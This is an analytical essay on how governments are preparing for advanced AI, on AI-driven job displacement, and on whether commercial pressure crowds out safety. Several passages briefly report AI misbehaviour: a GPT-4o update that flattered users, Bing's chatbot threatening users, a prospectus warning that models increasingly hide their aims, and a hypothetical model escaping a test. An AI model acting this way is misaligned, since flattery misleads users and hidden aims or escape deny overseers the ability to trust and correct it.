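Researchers at RAND Europe asked the European Commission for an "AGI Preparedness Report" within six months. A year later, the Commission doesn't appear to have appointed anyone to write it. If it appointed an author in December 2026, the report would be due in June 2027 on that schedule.

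Europe is still ahead of other governments in having rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. These rules are in the AI Act, alongside the duties on high-risk uses that lawmakers have postponed, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a specific danger across the Union. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model and require the company to reduce the risk. If that isn't enough, it can restrict the model or order the company to withdraw it from the European market.

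This is close to a trigger joined to a prepared action, and unlike the American accord it is legally binding. But like a British power to halt AI, it would not apply abroad, and using it could disrupt hospitals and banks that depend on the model. The Commission could find out how severe the disruption would be by rehearsing a withdrawal with a few large users, but there is no public sign that it has done so. The preparedness report would be a natural place to assign that rehearsal.

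### China's emergency system

China has addressed AI risks partly through its general system for disasters. In February 2025, it revised its *National Emergency Response Plan* and included AI among the risks officials must watch for. The advantage is that officials already use this system for floods and epidemics, so they know who reports to whom and have practised working together.

The weakness is that AI accidents may not resemble floods. Chinese authorities have published no clear threshold for when an AI system that is slipping out of control or nearing human level counts as an emergency. A separate *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which Chinese standards officials updated in September 2025, discusses the danger of losing control of AI, but it is guidance for developers and users and doesn't specify what an emergency official should shut down.

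China is most specific about adoption. Under the State Council's *AI Plus* policy of August 2025, AI agents and similar products should reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and AI should have reshaped the economy and society by 2035. These targets give ministries and local officials a reason to install AI quickly, but not the same reason to prepare an income for workers it replaces or to keep a way of running services without it. A Chinese city could therefore meet its targets while becoming very vulnerable to an AI failure.

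### Canada's day of scenarios

On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day exercise in Ottawa with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part. Cass-Beggs and da Mota published the results in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026).

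The exercise varied how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many leading developers there are. It then covered five situations in 2030.

| Situation in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI stops improving | Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| AI is advanced but short of AGI | People gradually lose their say in decisions | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
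| Several controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast wars | International cooperation to reduce conflict |
| One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | International cooperation so that it serves everyone |
| Superintelligence that nobody controls | Human extinction | International cooperation to prevent anyone building it |

The Canadian exercise fills the gap in the British set by including two cases in which superintelligence obeys its owners. In those cases, even a perfectly safe AI is dangerous if one government or company commands it. The exercise also gives a response to each case, which the British scenarios deliberately avoid.

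The responses are still far from instructions that Canada could follow. Three of the five are forms of international cooperation, which Canada can't bring about by itself. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that if the leading AI powers refuse to cooperate, other countries should prepare agreements that those powers could join later. They also want governments to prevent AGI from being developed anywhere until the risk has been judged tolerable through a legitimate process. That goes well beyond Canadian policy, and the report represents only their own views. The officials who took part were free to ignore it, and the Canadian government has no public plan based on it.

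The exercise was cheap, and thirty people learned something about a problem that few officials had studied at the time. But a one-day exercise goes out of date, and this one took place before any of the events that now dominate the debate, including OpenAI's accident and the sudden acceleration of AI research at Anthropic. Repeating it every year would cost very little and would let officials see which of their earlier answers no longer held.

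### Two international calls

The suggested response to the worst Canadian cases is international action. Two groups of leaders offered some in November 2026, but they promised less than the headlines implied.

On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories support outside testing of models "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

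The alerts are the useful part, because if a model in one country broke out of a test and attacked companies in another, a quick warning could save days. But a company can decide that outside testing isn't appropriate for its next model without breaking its commitment, and the call sets no penalty for companies that do break their commitments.

Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The request is not binding, because a secretary-general can propose rules but cannot impose them. Guterres's term also ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do nearly all the persuading.

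A year is enough time to negotiate a declaration, but probably not a treaty with inspections. By November 2027, negotiators could still reach smaller agreements, such as a shared definition of a serious AI accident and a phone line in each capital that is staffed day and night. Countries would need both before they could run anything like the monitored deal in Plan A, and neither requires them to trust one another much.

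### Nobody is planning for 2050

Most of these efforts look no further than 2030. The American task force has 120 days, and the Pentagon committee expires in 2027. The British scenarios stop at 2030, apart from a page or so on each one's path to 2040, and China's targets run to 2035. None of the governments has a public plan for human-level AI arriving after 2046, although Ord puts the chance of that at about 40%, including the chance that it never arrives.

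Forecasts have shortened so much that governments are right to start with the near term, but they can also plan further ahead, as they do for other dangers. Britain's Environment Agency has a flood plan for the Thames that runs to 2100. The agency monitors sea level and other signs of change, reviews the plan every ten years, and expects to decide by about 2040 how to replace or improve the Thames Barrier, with the work finished by 2070. Nobody knows how high the sea will be in 2100, so the plan sets dates for decisions and leaves later officials to choose how high to build.

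A government could treat AI in the same way at little extra cost. Britain's scenarios already need regular updating, and each new edition could include one future in which human-level AI hasn't arrived by 2050. Officials would then have to ask whether schools still taught the skills people would need, and whether public services could still switch AI suppliers.

### Was Bill Gates right?

In September 2026, Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told Reuters that no government was ready for the changes AI would bring to society (*Governments worldwide are way behind on AI, says Bill Gates*, The Straits Times, 2026). Like Russell, he compared AI to aliens, but he described them as having already landed. He had been optimistic about AI until recently, but now worried about jobs, attacks and addiction to AI companions.

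Gates said he had been talking to world leaders about his concerns, but he gave no measure of how ready governments are. No outsider, including Gates, can know what every government has prepared in secret. A country may also be readier than its AI documents suggest. One with generous unemployment benefits and well-rehearsed cyber defences could cope better than a country that had published five AI scenarios but had neither.

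Even so, the public record supports him, most clearly on the changes to society he meant. Nearly everything governments have done since the summer concerns controlling AI models or reporting their accidents. None of the governments discussed here has announced a payment that would start automatically if AI-related job losses rose. His statement is a little too sweeping about controlling AI. Europe already had the legal power to withdraw dangerous models when he spoke, and the American accord followed two weeks later.

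The table rates what governments have made public about human-level AI, using the five parts of a working plan. The ratings are judgements.

| | Responsible body | Trigger | Prepared action | Resources | Rehearsal or test | Looks ahead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Partial: advisers and a testing institute | None; departments should find their own | None; new powers only proposed | Good for testing models | Paper exercises, such as the health department's | 2030, with notes to 2040 |
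| United States | Yes: a task force and a Pentagon committee | Accident reports, once the channel is working | None published | Large, but some offices lack staff | None made public | 2027 |
| European Union | Yes: the Commission | Yes: an alert from its scientists | Yes: restrict or withdraw a model in Europe | Partial | None made public | No set date |
| China | Yes, through the general emergency system | Unclear for AI | General emergency measures | Large | Yes, for other disasters | 2035, for adoption |
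| Canada | Partial: the Privy Council Office | None | Suggestions from two authors | Unclear | One day in 2025 | 2030 |
| Paris Call | None | A serious incident | Shared alerts | Left to the signatories | None made public | No set date |
| UN call | None yet | None | None | None yet | None | November 2027 |

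## Is AI being deployed to cut labour costs instead of to prepare?

Companies are adopting AI quickly, while governments have been slow to prepare for job losses. Several critics blame the industry's priorities. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that technology companies have steered AI towards replacing and monitoring workers when they could have made it more useful to those workers. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders published a staff report warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, though the estimate relied on ChatGPT's answers about which jobs were at risk. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

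Between them, these critics make three claims:

1. Firms adopt language models mainly to save on labour.
2. Adoption is displacing workers.
3. The commercial push crowds out preparation for safety.

Whether companies deploy AI to cut labour costs and whether it succeeds are questions that need separate evidence, because a company might buy AI to cut its staff and then find that the AI isn't good enough. Something like this happened at Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In early 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 it began recruiting people for customer service again, and its chief executive admitted that the company had given cost too much weight and ended up with lower quality.

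### Why firms might automate too much

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain how automation can hurt workers without adding much to output. When a firm automates a task, the people who did it lose that work, but the firm saves money, which can lower prices and create jobs elsewhere. Over time, new tasks also appear that people do better than machines. Workers as a group gain only if the savings and new tasks create more work than automation removes.

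Suppose a company pays $10 in wages for each customer call it handles:

- If AI handles a call for $9, the company saves $1. Prices barely fall, so customers have little extra to spend.
- If AI handles a call for $1, the company saves $9, and somebody can spend that money on other things.

The call handlers lose the same amount of work either way. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the $9 kind a "so-so" technology, and their examples include self-checkout tills and automated phone menus. Mediocre AI can therefore be worse for workers than very good AI, if there is other work for people to do.

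Taxes can make this worse. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at roughly 25–33% but equipment and software at about 5%. At rates of 25% and 5%, a call that takes $8 of labour costs the employer $10, while handling the same call with $9 of computing costs $9.45. The company saves 55 cents by switching to AI, even though the country uses $9 of resources to replace $8 of labour.

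Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, extends the argument to politics in *The Turing Trap* (2022), named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. He argues that engineers who try to imitate people build machines that replace workers. The workers then lose bargaining power, and wealth and political influence move to the machines' owners. He calls this a trap because people who have lost their influence can't easily vote or bargain for a different outcome. AI that helps people do things they couldn't do before would keep them indispensable and able to insist on a share of the gains.

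He also thinks imitating human work is a poor goal. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had built robots to do all the work of ancient Greece, people would have had plenty of leisure and cheap pottery, but no modern medicine.

Both theories explain why companies might replace workers too often, but neither shows that they do. The same AI model can replace one bookkeeper and help another. But The Turing Trap describes the leading developers' stated goal quite well. A system that met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter could substitute for most workers.

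### What firms want from AI

In McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025*, 80% of respondents said that efficiency was one of their company's aims for AI. Efficiency can mean lower costs or more output from the same staff, and the companies that reported the greatest benefits often wanted growth or innovation too. Over the coming year, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their company's workforce by at least 3%, 43% expected little change and 13% expected it to grow.

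*Firm Data on AI* (2026), a larger survey by Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, gives a better idea of how companies expect to use the gains. It covered almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, who on average expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years, increase output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. They therefore expect to take roughly half of the gain as extra output and half as a smaller workforce. If they wanted only to save on labour, they would keep output the same and cut employment by about 1.4%. More than 80% said AI had so far had no effect on either employment or productivity.

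In surveys like these, chief executives may exaggerate savings to please investors or play down job cuts to reassure staff, so records of how people use AI are a useful check on their answers. Anthropic's *Economic Index* sorts requests to its Claude models by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. In the September 2025 edition, users handed over the task in 77% of requests made through the interface businesses use to build Claude into their software, compared with about half of those in the ordinary chat app.

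This suggests that businesses prefer to automate, but it overstates how far they are replacing people. Companies use that interface because they want software to run without someone typing each request. A program that sorts invoices overnight automates a task that may be only a small part of anyone's job.

Some companies openly sell AI as a replacement for workers. In 2024 the San Francisco start-up Artisan advertised its sales software on billboards reading "Stop Hiring Humans". Larger companies tell investors that their market is most of the world's office work. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing values knowledge work at more than $40 trillion in 2025 (quoted in Scherer, 2026, *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn’t Nigh*). SpaceX had earlier claimed a market of $28.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*).

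Analysts regarded an earlier Anthropic estimate of $30 trillion as being as much marketing as mathematics, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate*. Scherer offers a rough check on the newer figure:

1. All American wages and salaries come to about $12 trillion a year.
2. If knowledge workers earn two-thirds of that, which is generous, their share is $8 trillion.
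3. The United States does about 43% of the world's knowledge-intensive work, so the world total is $8 trillion ÷ 0.43, or about $18.6 trillion.

Anthropic's prospectus describes making these workers "meaningfully more productive", not replacing them. Customers' spending so far is consistent with either. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but that those payments came to less than 0.1% of their total expenses in the third quarter. At that level of spending, these companies are unlikely to be replacing a large part of their workforce, but AI is so much cheaper than labour that they could still be replacing a fair number of people.

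Saving on labour is therefore one of the main reasons firms adopt AI, but calling it *the* main reason is an overstatement. Executives expect AI to increase output as well as reduce staff, and they may change their plans if customers don't want the extra output.

### The missing jobs for young workers

The best-known evidence of displacement comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who have tracked it since August 2025. The latest edition of their paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with, and compares employment in June 2026 with November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

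Between 2022 and 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development and customer service, and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 1,000 young people who had an exposed job in 2022, there were about 890 in 2026. If employment in exposed jobs had grown as fast as in the other groups, there would have been about 1,100, so the shortfall is about 19%.

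Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall, and total employment at the firms rose by about 6%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people. They didn't dismiss more of them, and departures from exposed jobs fell. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to take over tasks. Where people mostly use it as an assistant, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. One possible reason is that AI is good at what textbooks teach and worse at what people learn through years of practice. Base pay hardly changed, whereas Imas expects wages to fall before jobs do.

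Critics have proposed several other causes. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, while others pointed to remote work or to technology companies hiring too many people during the pandemic. Scherer notes that employment of junior software developers began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, when the American job market was cooling from a record high.

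The researchers have answers to some of these objections. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or adjust for interest rates. It has also kept growing, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates peaked.

Education is harder to account for. In a related test comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, the gap for young workers is about 18%. Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree cuts it to 9%, and adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well cuts it to 8%. The margin of error on that last figure is about 11 points either way, so the remaining gap could be anything from zero to 19%. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that degrees provide, in which case adjusting for degrees removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. The payroll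 data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The sample also contains few very small firms, and it includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout, so it leaves out jobs at new companies. National surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call the results descriptive and say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

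Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a government household survey to compare recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. They found no significant rise in any of these comparisons. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added almost two percentage points to the graduates' rate, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly in 2026 either.

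These results are compatible with the payroll gap. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a shop instead may be much worse off, but the household survey counts them as employed. In the payroll records, they are missing from the exposed occupation. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have also found reduced hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

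### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

The investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers normally lay off or dismiss well over 1.5 million people a month.

The count is too low in one way, because it leaves out companies that stop hiring or don't replace people who leave. If *Canaries in the Coal Mine* is right that AI mainly reduces hiring, the count misses most of AI's effect on jobs. As of June, Goldman's model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries.

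It may also be too high, because a company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Blaming AI makes management look modern and sounds better than admitting weak sales. Amazon's job cuts show how hard it is to tell whether AI is the real reason. When the company announced 14,000 cuts in October 2025, it stressed in a memo to staff how much AI was changing business. Two days later, its chief executive said that the cuts weren't really driven by AI, "not right now at least", and attributed them to company culture.

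Another count suggests that the reasons companies give for layoffs depend on more than technology. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, found that the planned cuts employers blamed on AI fell from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October. AI was improving and spreading during those months, so its ability to replace people can't explain the 97% fall. A few big announcements in May, or a change in what companies think investors want to hear, would explain it better.

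Companies can also cut jobs because of AI without automating the work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that whether or not AI is replacing the jobs, the money for them is going to AI. For example, a company might dismiss 500 people to pay for data centres.

The table shows these measures alongside the national unemployment rate, which HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026).

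| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs blamed on AI (Goldman) | 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026 | Misses reduced hiring and relies on companies' stated reasons |
| Net jobs lost in affected industries (Goldman) | About 11,000 a month as of June 2026 | Depends on Goldman's model |
| Young workers in exposed jobs (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | 19% below where they would be if they had kept pace | Education may explain part of it |
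| Recent graduates' unemployment (Fairlie and Wu) | No significant rise in summer 2026 | Misses graduates who take worse jobs |
| National unemployment rate | 4.0% in November 2026 | Hides changes in small groups |

AI is also already creating work. Goldman estimates that since 2022, employment in the kinds of construction data centres need has grown by 319,000 more than the general trend in construction. Lichtenberg cautions that this figure is not a headcount and that the work ends when the buildings are finished. These jobs are also little help to a graphic designer in another state. New kinds of work matter far more over longer periods. David Autor and colleagues found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. But that change took nearly eighty years, and nothing guarantees that new work will keep appearing once AI can learn it as quickly as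 people can.

Losing a job can do lasting harm. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a job, and that those aged 35 and over suffer most. So younger people are having trouble getting into these occupations, while older ones do well unless they lose their jobs.

The effects may also be spreading. In August, Goldman thought they were confined to "a narrow set of industries and workers". By late October, it also saw them in finance, telecommunications and administrative services, according to a memo described in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026).

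In 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect on the American labour market. Both could be right, because Amodei was making a forecast and McCrory was describing the present. Only about a quarter of American workplaces use AI, and another 28% expect to start within six months.

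AI adoption is probably displacing young people entering a few occupations, but not, so far, the workforce as a whole. The lack of a wave of layoffs wouldn't rule out displacement, because a company can shrink an occupation for years just by not hiring.

### A trillion dollars for AI, and how much for safety?

The amount companies are investing in AI makes it look easy to prove that preparation is being neglected. Goldman puts worldwide capital spending on AI at more than $1 trillion for 2026. That is more than 10,000 times the 2025 budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest public bodies of its kind, which was about £66 million (somewhat under $90 million).

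That ratio is misleading, though, because the two figures measure different things. The trillion dollars pays for chips, buildings and power equipment, while safety spending goes mainly to researchers' salaries and computing time. The institute's budget also covers only one public body in one country. It leaves out what the companies spend on safety, for which there is no reliable public total.

The companies' own spending could be large. If monitoring adds 20% to computing costs, as OpenAI estimates, a company that spends $1 billion on computing would spend another $200 million on monitoring, more than twice the British institute's budget. Some work is also hard to classify as either safety or commercial. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, and the same data centre can run safety tests and serve customers.

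The share of computing power that a company sets aside for safety research would be a fairer measure. In July 2023, OpenAI promised Leike's team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. The team broke up less than a year later, and people familiar with its work told *Fortune* in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that amount.

Profit can pay for safety as well as compete with it. A company with no revenue couldn't afford OpenAI's monitoring, and safety researchers need access to the most capable models, which only rich companies can train. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit that controls it promised to spend $25 billion on curing diseases and protecting society against AI's risks. That is a large sum, but even if it were all spent in one year, it would equal only 2.5% of 2026's investment in AI. Funding safety this way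 also gives the developer a large say in which risks get attention.

### When commercial pressure affects a safety decision

Some individual decisions suggest that companies would give up a sale to be safe, and others suggest that they wouldn't. These decisions are better evidence than spending totals, which can't show this either way.

OpenAI employees told *The Washington Post* that the company had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a fixed launch date in May 2024, and had sent out invitations to the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

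In another case, described by OpenAI itself, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Some of the company's expert testers had said beforehand that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, because its standard tests looked fine and users in a trial liked the new version. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The company had given more weight to what users liked than to the testers' unease, which could happen without any executive choosing profit over safety.

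Competition affects longer-term promises too. Anthropic dropped its written commitment to pause because rivals might not stop. Its prospectus warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also warns that Anthropic may become less able to measure whether its models have the right aims, because the models are getting better at hiding their aims. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings don't show how Anthropic will act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the document plays down Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He reads the company's core business plan as getting AI to improve itself, on the grounds that it would otherwise lose to its rivals.

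Anthropic's contracts add to the pressure to release models, because holding one back may reduce revenue while most of the company's bills stay the same. Many of its customers pay for what they use and can leave, but Anthropic has committed to paying for years of computing capacity whether or not it uses it. Fried reports commitments of $637 billion, while Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. Payments to SpaceX alone are due to reach $3.1 billion a month, although either company can cancel with 90 days' notice.

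Even so, Anthropic can afford to wait for a while. It had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to cover the SpaceX bill for over three years. Outside shareholders also can't easily force it to hurry. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, a trust with no financial stake can appoint most of the board, and the company has a legal duty to balance investors' returns against the public benefit. The strongest pressure to hurry probably comes from rivals.

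Companies have also put revenue at risk. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump responded by telling federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a risk to national security. Nolan notes that Anthropic expects the dispute to put off some customers. OpenAI abandoned a finished model in September because of how it behaved. Anthropic paused new releases on 30 November, the same month its shares began trading.

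Commercial pressure has weakened some safety decisions but has not decided all of them. Companies acted most hastily in 2024 and 2025, then gave up the most for safety in 2026, after serious accidents. They may have learned, or the dangers may have become too obvious to ignore.

### Has gradual release helped society prepare?

AI companies answer that selling AI is itself a form of preparation. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argues that releasing a series of steadily better models lets people try them, discover what goes wrong, adapt the economy and pass laws while the stakes are still fairly low. Developers learn too, through "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". Nobody would have that chance if a company built human-level AI in secret and released it all at once.

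Altman also thought it safer to start developing AI early and improve it slowly. If developers waited while the world's stock of chips kept growing, he argued, someone could later use all those chips at once and AI would improve very suddenly.

Releasing models to the public has taught developers things their own tests missed. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. In long conversations, the chatbot threatened some users and told a reporter that it loved him. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. OpenAI likewise learned how badly its flattering model behaved only after releasing it. Both companies fixed the problem within days, and the models were too weak to do much damage in the meantime.

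Economists also needed several years of wide AI use to learn that hiring of young workers might fall before other workers lose their jobs. A government that wants early warning now knows to watch recruitment as well as layoffs.

Society has been much slower to act on what it learns, even though gradual release gives governments time to respond. Tools that could generate realistic images reached the public in 2022, but the EU's ban on AI for making fake nudes took effect only in December 2026. Four years after ChatGPT's release, most unemployment systems still work much as they did before.

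Release also speeds up the process it is supposed to keep gradual. Within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Google's managers declared a "code red" and hurried to bring out their own products. Popular products then attracted this year's trillion dollars of investment. Developers' success has made the supply of chips grow much faster, whereas Altman's argument assumed that they would use up a supply that was growing anyway.

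The argument is weakest for the most capable AI, because the public can adapt only to models it can use, and the leading companies now keep stronger ones for themselves. OpenAI's July accident involved agents working inside the company, so no amount of public experience with earlier products would have revealed it. Holding back a dangerous model protects the public but also widens the gap between what people have seen and what exists. A company could narrow that gap by publishing what its unreleased models can do, or by letting outside testers report on them.

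In 2023, Altman wrote that the balance of benefits and harms might shift if releases helped criminals, disrupted the economy or sped up an unsafe race, and that OpenAI would then change its plans. He also pointed to a cap on investors' returns as a protection against pursuing unlimited profit. OpenAI removed that cap when it restructured in 2025.

The claim that commerce crowds out safety is therefore only partly right about controlling AI models, because companies spend heavily on that work and have sometimes stopped even when stopping was expensive. The claim is more accurate about preparing workers and public services, because no customer pays for that work and companies have mostly treated selling their products as a substitute for it.
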